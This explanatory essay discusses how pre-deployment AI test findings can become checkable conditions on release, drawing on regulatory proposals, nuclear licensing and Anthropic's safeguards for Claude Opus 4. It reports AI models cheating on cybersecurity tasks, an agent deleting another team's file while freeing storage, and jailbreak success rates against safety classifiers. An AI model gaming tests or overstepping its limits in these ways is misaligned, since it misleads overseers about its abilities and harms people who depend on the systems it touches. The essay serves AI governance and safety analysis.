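# Turning AI test findings into enforceable conditions on deployment

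## What counts as a test finding and what makes a condition checkable

In pre-deployment testing, testers examine an AI model before its developer puts it into use. They try to establish what harm the model could help someone do, how it behaves when it works unsupervised, and how well its protections hold against people who want to get past them. Developers use the results to decide whether and on what terms to release the model, and publish many of them in a system card, a long document that accompanies the release. After release, a test result binds someone only if someone turns it into a condition, a requirement that must hold for the model to stay in use, written so that it can be checked. Regulators, developers and researchers disagree about who should write such conditions and how firmly to fix them. Part of the difficulty is that the tests measure quite different things.

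### Testing, deployment and monitoring

An evaluation is a structured test of a model in one area, such as biology or computer security. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of leading developers, describes the main ways of testing for dangerous abilities. The simplest is to compare a new model with an older one that its developer judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, for example, the developer infers that it is safe enough too. In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a skill that most would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model can supply it to a novice. In a threat simulation, novices work through a mock version of a long stretch of an attack, with and without the model, and testers use the difference in success rates to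 estimate how much the model adds.

Developers do much of this work themselves, though some bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outsiders often work under tight limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes testers with restricted access, little information and little time. It proposes three levels of access, from "black-box", where the tester can only send prompts and read the answers, to "white-box", where the tester can also inspect the model's inner workings. Developers can also decline to take part. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security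 Institute, a government testing body, might get no access to the two companies' new models. But in November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's latest system card, listed a section on the institute's testing.

Deployment is the step from testing to use, and it need not be public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, treats internal deployment (within the company) separately from external deployment (to customers). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. A condition that takes effect on public release does not cover this earlier internal use.

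A safeguard is a measure that stops or limits harmful behaviour. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, using a classifier (a smaller AI system that flags or blocks harmful requests and outputs), and setting rules about who may have access. The developer Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.1 for general use with safeguards that stop it from carrying out certain tasks in risky fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

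Monitoring is a looser word. In the US government publication *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use it for any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. They argue that monitoring has to complement testing, because controlled tests cannot reproduce the variety of real use and a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Their six categories of monitoring range from security against misuse to whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an elaborate system for internal traffic, which starts with automatic probes of the model's internal activity, passes through an AI reviewer and an investigating agent, and ends with a human response. But under the government definition, a company that checks only whether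 its servers respond is also monitoring.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A finding is a result that testers observed before release, reported with the model version, test set-up and number of trials. Without those details, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether its result still applies.

A capability finding describes what a model can do when someone tries to make it do it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a large rise in ability in Claude Mythos Preview and for that reason released it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Limiting who may use the model suits this kind of finding because the ability is always present and one skilled attacker may be enough to cause harm with it. Counting incidents would be a poor substitute, since the first one might be disastrous. Tests can also underestimate a model's ability because, as Ziosi and colleagues point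 out, testers may give it fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than its later users will have. A condition on capability therefore needs a second clause that requires a new test when the tools around the model improve.

A model's propensities are what it tends to do without being asked. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment of a coding model, defines unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with the model's intended use or safety standards. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured one such propensity, cheating. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt and audited all 1,518 runs for behavior such as searching the internet for a published solution. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against it became stricter, but eight models still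 passed tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

Because a few lines of text can change the rate this much, a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. A condition based on a propensity finding should therefore require someone to count how often the behaviour occurs in real use and to act when the count gets too high. The count needs a denominator, which is the exposure, or the amount of use in which the behaviour could occur, measured in requests, tasks or users. Where the evidence is thin, the condition can cap the exposure itself, for example at a maximum number of tasks.

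Safeguard findings concern how well a model resists deliberate attack. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security firm Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards, will succeed. For requests about biological weapons, that chance in November 2026 was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker also reports the share of ordinary tasks on which agents cheated, which was 0.8% for Astra and 8.0% for Neon. Jailbreak rates need different treatment from cheating rates because an attacker who fails can try again. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance on each would give an attacker better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

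Real attempts to break safeguards are not independent, and success depends heavily on skill. In one set of competition results on the tracker, participants broke the safeguards in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. A condition on safeguards has to address the people who can break them. It might set how soon the developer must close a jailbreak after learning of it, whom the developer must tell, and how many suspicious attempts an account may make before it loses access.

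Some figures combine capability and conduct findings. In the baseline runs that Kouremetis audited, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Anyone who treated the pass rate as a capability finding would overrate the models' skill and miss the cheating. Some findings also apply to only one version of a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model in two forms: Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply for access. Anthropic had released version 5.1 in the same way. A finding about the underlying model's knowledge of biology applies to both forms, but a jailbreak rate for Fable does not apply to Mythos, so a condition that cites such a rate must state which form it covers.

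### The six parts of a condition

A condition is checkable if someone other than its author can establish whether the developer has met it. It must specify the quantity measured, the threshold, the period or exposure, the source of the data, the person or body who must report or decide, and the consequence.

The quantity needs a definition narrow enough that two people would count the same events. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Gray Swan test in which cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Someone who counted only tampering with the scoring would not have counted that run as cheating.

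Older industries offer a model for specifying the threshold and the exposure. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Without "per flight-hour", that figure would be meaningless. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that oblige them to add protections. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a proxy for risk, since it leaves out how likely and how severe the harm would be.

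Even a capability threshold helps little if outsiders cannot tell where it is. Anthropic has a second threshold for biological risk, CB-2, and decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The evidence included an exercise in which expert teams used the model and graders scored their reports; no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed it. Developers sometimes leave a threshold undefined on purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Anthropic's safety framework, its published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them, in which the company wrote that for some capabilities "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". This was candid and may well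 have been right at the time, but nobody could hold the company to a threshold it had not defined.

The outcome of a dispute would probably depend on the source of the data and the person responsible, but these get less attention than the numbers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what that means. A developer and a tester could disagree in good faith about whether the access was enough. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor, what they should monitor and when as open questions. The choice of who monitors affects how far anyone can trust the results. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the developer picks and pays the assessor, sets the scope and may be able to block publication of bad results.

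Some developers' policies attach only the instruction "do not release" or "stop development" to a threshold, while others tie each threshold to specific security measures. Either can work as a condition, provided the policy also specifies who declares the threshold crossed.

The promise "we will monitor for misuse" has almost none of these six parts. The table compares it with a version that has all six. The numbers are invented, and anyone writing a real condition would have to justify theirs.

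| Part | "We will monitor for misuse" | The promise rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | "Misuse", with no definition | Requests in which the model gives working help with an attack on someone else's computer system, as two reviewers confirm |
| Threshold | None | More than 5 such requests |
| Period or exposure | None | In a random sample of 100,000 requests, each month |
| Source of data | Unstated | The developer's logs, from which an outside auditor draws the sample |
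| Who reports or decides | "We" | The auditor, who reports the count to the regulator within 72 hours |
| Consequence | None | The developer restricts the model to vetted customers until a new sample contains 5 or fewer |

A developer could keep the original promise by reading a few conversations a year. The rewritten condition is specific enough that an outsider could prove the developer had broken it. But a checkable condition can still be a bad one, because making it precise can leave risks out. This one does not cover fraud, or an attacker who splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, and a monthly sample of 100,000 will usually miss an event that happens once in ten million requests.

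### A hypothetical agent

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Before release, the agent completes 3,000 test tasks without once working around a stated restriction, such as an instruction to stay out of certain files. After release, it performs 1,000,000 tasks a day.

This is a propensity finding, and the test is large by current standards. Kouremetis audited 69 runs per model. But the deployed agent will complete another 3,000 tasks in under five minutes. Whether a clean test record justifies release at that scale, and with what threshold or cap, depends on how high a rate of workarounds the test could have missed and whether the test tasks resemble the real ones.

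A regulator might give the agent a conditional approval, like those some medicines receive. This allows a product to be used before the evidence about it is complete, but its maker must meet certain terms to keep the approval.

People who want test findings to bind after release hold three main views about how to set the conditions. Some want a regulator to set them, as aviation authorities do for aircraft. Others would leave them to developers, who know their models best and already publish safety frameworks. A third group thinks AI changes too fast for fixed thresholds, and that developers should instead make a new argument from current evidence at each stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case as numbered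 claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

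## The case for conditions set by a regulator

Supporters of a regulator argue that a developer earns the revenue from an early release, while the public bears much of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that writes its own conditions can also rewrite them once they become expensive. Giving a public authority the power to permit a release, set its terms, and withdraw permission takes those decisions away from the company that profits from the release.

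Carpenter and Ezell (2024) doubt that approval regulation, the system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to medicines, would suit AI as things stand, but their analysis in *An FDA for AI?* offers a further argument for conditions set by a regulator. Under approval regulation, the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The tests and the power to refuse approval strengthen each other. Because the regulator's standard is usually higher than the firm's own, the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. A drug maker that is developing new products also wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge them. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would have a similar reason to comply with the conditions set on the previous one.

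*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, describes how American regulators gained the power to block a drug from sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. No one outside the company could require that test. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring drug makers to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

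### How a reactor's safety analysis becomes its operating limits

In nuclear power, operating conditions are already based on a safety analysis. The American rule, *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, or eCFR), requires anyone applying for a licence to run a reactor to propose technical specifications, the limits and checks that will govern the plant. The applicant must derive them from the plant's safety analysis, an assessment of what could go wrong and how the plant would cope. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can add others, and the approved specifications become part of the licence.

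In an example from an explanatory text by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analysis uses a maximum pressure of 1,325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) in the reactor's coolant system, so the licence sets that pressure as the limit. Above it, the plant would be outside the conditions the analysis examined, and nobody could rely on the analysis's conclusions.

If the licence treats this figure as a safety limit, the strictest category, the operator must set automatic protective devices to act somewhere below 1,325, so that they correct a rise in pressure before it reaches the limit. The operator must also test and calibrate the equipment. If the pressure exceeds the limit anyway, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the commission, investigate the cause and record what it has done to prevent a repeat. It cannot restart the reactor until the commission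 agrees.

A milder category covers equipment that has to work for the plant to run safely. When such equipment performs below the required level, the operator can either shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications already allow. An item belongs on this list if, for example, the accident analysis assumed it as a starting point or operating experience has shown that it matters to public safety, so the list can grow as operators learn. For older licences, a useful default makes the whole safety analysis binding if the licence designates no technical specifications. An AI regulator could copy this, so that a developer who proposed no conditions would be bound by every claim in its system card.

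The same procedure would work for the hypothetical agent that performs a million tasks a day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer's safety analysis assumes the agent works around a restriction at most once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times a day. The regulator makes that rate the limit. An automatic control slows the agent down if it reaches half that rate, or 50 a day. Each week an auditor plants known workarounds in the logs to check that the detector finds them. If the detector breaks, the agent may continue only on tasks that a person approves. If the rate passes the limit, the developer suspends the agent, notifies the regulator and waits for permission to resume. The 3,000 clean test tasks are too few to show that the rate is as low as the limit, so the regulator would have to ask for more tests or begin with a smaller release.

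The measurement is harder to transfer to AI than the procedure. Pressure is a single physical quantity that a gauge can measure continuously, and engineers know roughly how much a vessel can withstand. A workaround is counted only if a person or another model identifies it, and no one has established the rate at which workarounds become dangerous.

### What the AI proposals would require after release

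*Certified Safe* follows the reactor model most closely, though it is modelled on aircraft certification. It covers any model whose planned training exceeds a high threshold of computation, and requires approval before training and again before deployment. To get approval for training, the developer gives the regulator details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities will develop, and proof of agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator writes a "certification basis", a list of requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. If the finished model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the legal conditions of use, and instructions for continued safety, which list the measures the developer must maintain after release. Together, these two documents would serve the same purpose as a reactor's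 technical specifications.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the think tank Third Way, also proposes a mandatory review before release, with models that fail kept off the market. Review would continue after release, and any decision to block or release a model would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Sexton suggests that either the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, or private auditors licensed by the government could do the reviews. The memo sets out the qualities of a good system and leaves the measurements to the reviewer.

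The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is more specific. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and add duties as companies grow. Large developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, would have to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds and comply with it. This would make a voluntary promise legally binding, but developers would still choose their own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

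Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts roughly five such developers. At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad one. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will carry out any corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether that is enough. If new information or new abilities in a model invalidate an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must submit a further report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. This duty is the closest thing in the bill to a continuing condition, because it requires a favourable assessment to stay true after release.

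The bill also requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An IVO must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of concluding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

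The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. An order can apply to particular users or purposes and can depend on whether a named safeguard is in place. For instance, the Secretary could keep a model available to vetted security firms while a specified classifier is running. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew a final order. Each violation can cost up to $10 million per day.

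Smaller problems could fall outside these duties. Suppose the hypothetical agent began to work around restrictions ten times as often as its developer had predicted. The 72-hour report would be due only if the agent was deceiving its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, or if the episodes amounted to "loss of control", a term the bill's definitions leave open. Otherwise the change might go unreported until the IVO's next report. Sexton separately objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

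*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would deal with the agent better. It would require developers to define their thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, and to state in advance the conditions under which they would stop development or deployment. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks containing these commitments. Later revisions could change the technical requirements but could not lower the margin of safety.

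The British government has no comparable powers to build on. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. That cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or act when the institute's assessment is worse than their own. Several of the ten gaps the committee wants to close concern the period after release: Britain has no mandatory incident reporting, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee also suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty could cover harms that no list of conditions mentions, but developers might not learn what it required until a court decided.

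Some companies also want binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also asks legislators to create a graduated set of powers in advance, from demands for more information, monitoring and deployment conditions up to restrictions on computing power. A regulator that can only ban a model may hesitate to act on a modest breach. Microsoft would make reports of defined critical incidents mandatory and handle near misses through a protected channel, so that companies have less reason to hide them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that reaches further into the development process. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block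 risky training. Developers would also face a condition on internal use, waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

### The proposals by the six parts of a condition

The table sets these proposals beside the reactor's pressure limit.

| Proposal | Quantity | Threshold | Period or exposure | Source of data | Who reports or decides | Consequence |
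|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor limit | Coolant pressure | 1,325 psig | Whenever the plant runs | Plant instruments, with required checks | Operator reports; commission permits restart | Shutdown |
| *Certified Safe* | Each item in the certification basis | Regulator sets it for each model | Before deployment, with continuing duties | Experiments that the regulator checks | Regulator | No legal deployment without approval |
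| Sexton | Whether the model is safe to release | Reviewer's judgement | Before and after release | Independent evaluation, including secret information | CAISI or licensed auditors | Release or block, for a limited time |
| House of Representatives bill | Critical incidents and catastrophic risk | One incident, or an imminent risk | 72 hours for urgent notices; six months for assessments | Developer's records, open to the IVO | Developer and IVO report; Secretary decides | Fines, suspension or restriction |
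| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Harms that government would define | Government sets it | Before and after release | Guaranteed model access, independent verification | Government, answerable to Parliament | Restriction or halt |
| Amodei | Gain in ability over the last model | "Much stronger" | 60 to 90 days | Outside tests and evaluators inside companies | Government | Delay, or a block on training |
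| Microsoft | Capability, autonomy and risk | Graduated boundaries | Before release, then as risk rises | Company, third-party and government tests | Government | From extra monitoring to limits on computing power |

The AI proposals are fairly specific about who decides and what happens as a result, but much vaguer about what to measure and where to set the threshold. This is partly sensible, because only law can compel access to a model or order its suspension, while a legislature is badly placed to choose an acceptable rate of workarounds. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers to judge each developer's framework and keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute.

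The drawback is that the verifier then decides what "adequate" means. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could apply that test to the same evidence and disagree. Reactor law avoids this problem while staying flexible. The regulation sets the procedure, the plant's own analysis produces the number, and the operator is then bound by that number. *Certified Safe* and the ARI blueprint come closest to this arrangement, which is the best case for a regulator because legislators don't have to know the right threshold for every model before passing the law.

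### Whether approval suits a product like AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work. A drug regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same from one patient to the next. Companies and users can change an AI model after approval by fine-tuning it (training it further on new material) or by connecting it to other software, and either can alter the risk. It is then unclear when a modified model counts as a new product, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another.

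A regulator can partly address this by tying conditions to a named version and specifying which changes require a new assessment. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for "substantial modification", and an emergency order would by default extend to models made by modifying the original model's weights. Such conditions work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers and can see the changes. If another company builds a product around the model, the regulator may need to place conditions on that company too. Carpenter and Ezell warn that such companies often lack the information and expertise to test what they deploy.

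Carpenter and Ezell's objection about uncertainty is harder to answer. Drug regulators know most of the ways a medicine can hurt people, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each will happen. With AI, some harms can't be given a reliable probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Tests tend to cover the harms that testers have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare these tests with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

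Their own reply is that regulators can learn from experience. Drug law took most of a century to develop, and in 1906 it began with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale, but no veto on therapeutic drugs. Incident reports under a light regime could likewise show an AI regulator what to measure under a stricter one. But they concede that a society may not recover from a catastrophic harm in time to learn from it. The objection is therefore stronger against a certificate that declares a model safe than against conditions on things that someone can count. A regulator that cannot estimate the chance of a disaster can still require a suspension when workarounds exceed a stated rate, though this gives no protection against a disaster that comes without that warning.

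AI risks can also spread in ways that drug risks usually do not, because thieves can copy the weights of a model that never passed review, and a developer in another country can build something similar. This is why *Certified Safe* puts its first gate before training and includes security among the requirements. Carpenter and Ezell add that governments may be able to detect large training runs because of the computing power they need. They also find some encouragement in medicine, where Europe moved towards the stricter American standards, although many would have expected a race to the bottom. None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights. Withdrawing permission would not recover downloaded copies, so a regulator would have to set its conditions for such a model before release.

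Carpenter and Ezell, too, worry about enforcement, since even drug makers have often left required studies unfinished after approval. They note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and wants it to be at least $100 million. Without money on that scale, a regulator would have to take developers' figures largely on trust.

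### Delay and political misuse

Developers release models every few months, and Sexton, who favours mandatory review, accepts that an agency such as the FDA can take years to decide. Slow review delays a model's benefits, including its use in defending computer systems. The law can set the regulator a deadline. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after finding the original powers too weak. Sexton suggests letting trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first. Conditions can also reduce delay, because a regulator that can cap the number of tasks or users need not wait for evidence that would justify unlimited use.

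The danger of political misuse is real. Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto in practice, and cites the export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 out of service in June 2026 after another company reported a jailbreak. On this view, a statute would constrain a power that already exists. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to state the basis for an order and the criteria for lifting it. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. According to the section-by-section summary, this would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

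Those protections leave some room for abuse. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement, so a political appointee could overrule the government's own specialists. An administration could also give a different reason for its action, such as foreign policy. And 45 days is a long suspension for a product that a competitor may overtake within months. The ARI blueprint puts more of the burden on the government. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

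Moving decisions to private verifiers would reduce the White House's influence but might increase the developers', since developers pay the IVOs. The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm. ARI proposes paying IVOs from a fund the regulator administers, limiting how much of an IVO's revenue can come from any one developer, and eventually having the government choose one of the two verifiers in each area of risk. It would also withdraw the legal protection once the system depends on the IVOs' work.

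## The case for conditions written by the developer

Every regulator in the proposals above would rely on the developer for much of its information. The developer trained the model, holds the logs of its use and can run tests that outsiders usually cannot, such as questioning a version with the safeguards removed. The developer can also correct a bad rule quickly. Anthropic issued four versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and May 2025, while the FDA waited 24 years for Congress to lengthen its 60-day review period. On this view, the developer should write the conditions, publish them and keep to them.

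Such promises usually take the form of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer must have stated protections in place or stop. Much of the argument for these commitments is that they are made early. A company that waits until it has built a dangerous model must decide what to do while customers are waiting and competitors are close behind. A promise made two years earlier requires little sacrifice at the time, and staff and outsiders can hold the company to it later. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Its partners would keep their access to existing models during the pause, which would make stopping less expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, describes the commitment to pause or delay as perhaps the most notable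 part of the policy.

Other developers followed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, the research group that introduced the idea in 2023, counts twelve companies with published policies. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

### From a threshold to a halt

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) begins with capability thresholds. A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy compares this with what the same people could have done using the online resources of 2023. Fixing the year matters because if testers compared each model only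 with the one before it, the danger could grow in small steps without any single step looking serious.

Anthropic then has to find out whether a model is near the threshold, starting with a quick check of whether it is notably more capable than the last model tested in full. A model qualifies if its performance has improved as much as it would have from a fourfold increase in training computation, or if six months of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning have accumulated. A model that qualifies gets full testing, in which testers map the likely routes to harm, use a version of the model without refusal training, give it the tools a realistic attacker would have, and estimate how much it might still improve before the next round of testing.

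Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, or else act as though the model has already reached it. An inconclusive test therefore leads to stronger protection. This is the best feature of the design, since tests for rare and severe harms are often inconclusive.

CBRN-3 requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its deployment standard requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Its security standard requires Anthropic to protect the model's weights against most attackers, though not against states that target the company specifically. Anthropic must also confirm that the model does not need the next level of protection.

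If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking answers on certain subjects. If those fall short, it must replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem is security. It must also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard is in place. The company expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely.

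The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the board consults on changes to the policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

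Developers could bind themselves more tightly than this by writing conditions that include numerical thresholds, deadlines and approval from outside the company. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies behind the leading edge, has blanks for the benchmark scores that would trigger stricter measures. A company that adopted it would halt frontier development if it could not confirm, within four weeks of starting its evaluation, that its security matched the model's abilities. An outside organisation would also have to approve the company's argument for training a more powerful model.

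### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. One of the main tests was a trial of how much the model could help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

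According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a technical summary of the release, the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. The Opus 4 group's score was 2.53 times the control group's, below the threshold of 2.8. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released at the same time, was 1.70 times.

The measured ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, but the groups were too small and the margins too wide to show that the model was under the threshold. If the two scores lay at opposite ends of their stated ranges, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Expert testing gave another reason for doubt. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some of the outside experts who probed Opus 4 told the company it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested.

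Anthropic added protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed CBRN-3. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the same explanation in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company had been preparing the protections since its previous model and also wanted practice in running them. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, it reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model did not need them. Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked how the company had reached its decision and whether such tests measure the real danger. Even if they don't, the rule worked as its supporters would want, because doubt led to more protection when a commercial release was waiting.

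The main new safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers that blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower classifiers looked for anything these missed. Anthropic offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. To protect the weights, the company limited how fast data could leave its secure systems and required a second person to approve any employee's access. Anthropic had anticipated in its policy that 5 to 10% of staff would need to work on security, and it reported 5.2%. This is one of the few requirements that an outsider could check with a head count.

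Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives evidence that the classifiers worked. In a public challenge involving an earlier version, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. The classifiers that Anthropic later deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. In automated tests, the version intended for release blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 biology prompts that used known jailbreak methods. In one experiment, retraining on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The company could train a replacement classifier in 30 to 40 minutes, though checking and deploying it might take days. Few regulators could order a change to a safeguard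 that quickly, let alone make one.

The same document contains something close to a condition for the period after release. Anthropic expected that an effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in five to ten, or between 36 and 73 days a year. The company would look for such jailbreaks through its rewards programme and its hired monitors. If it learned of a change that could materially weaken its safety argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days".

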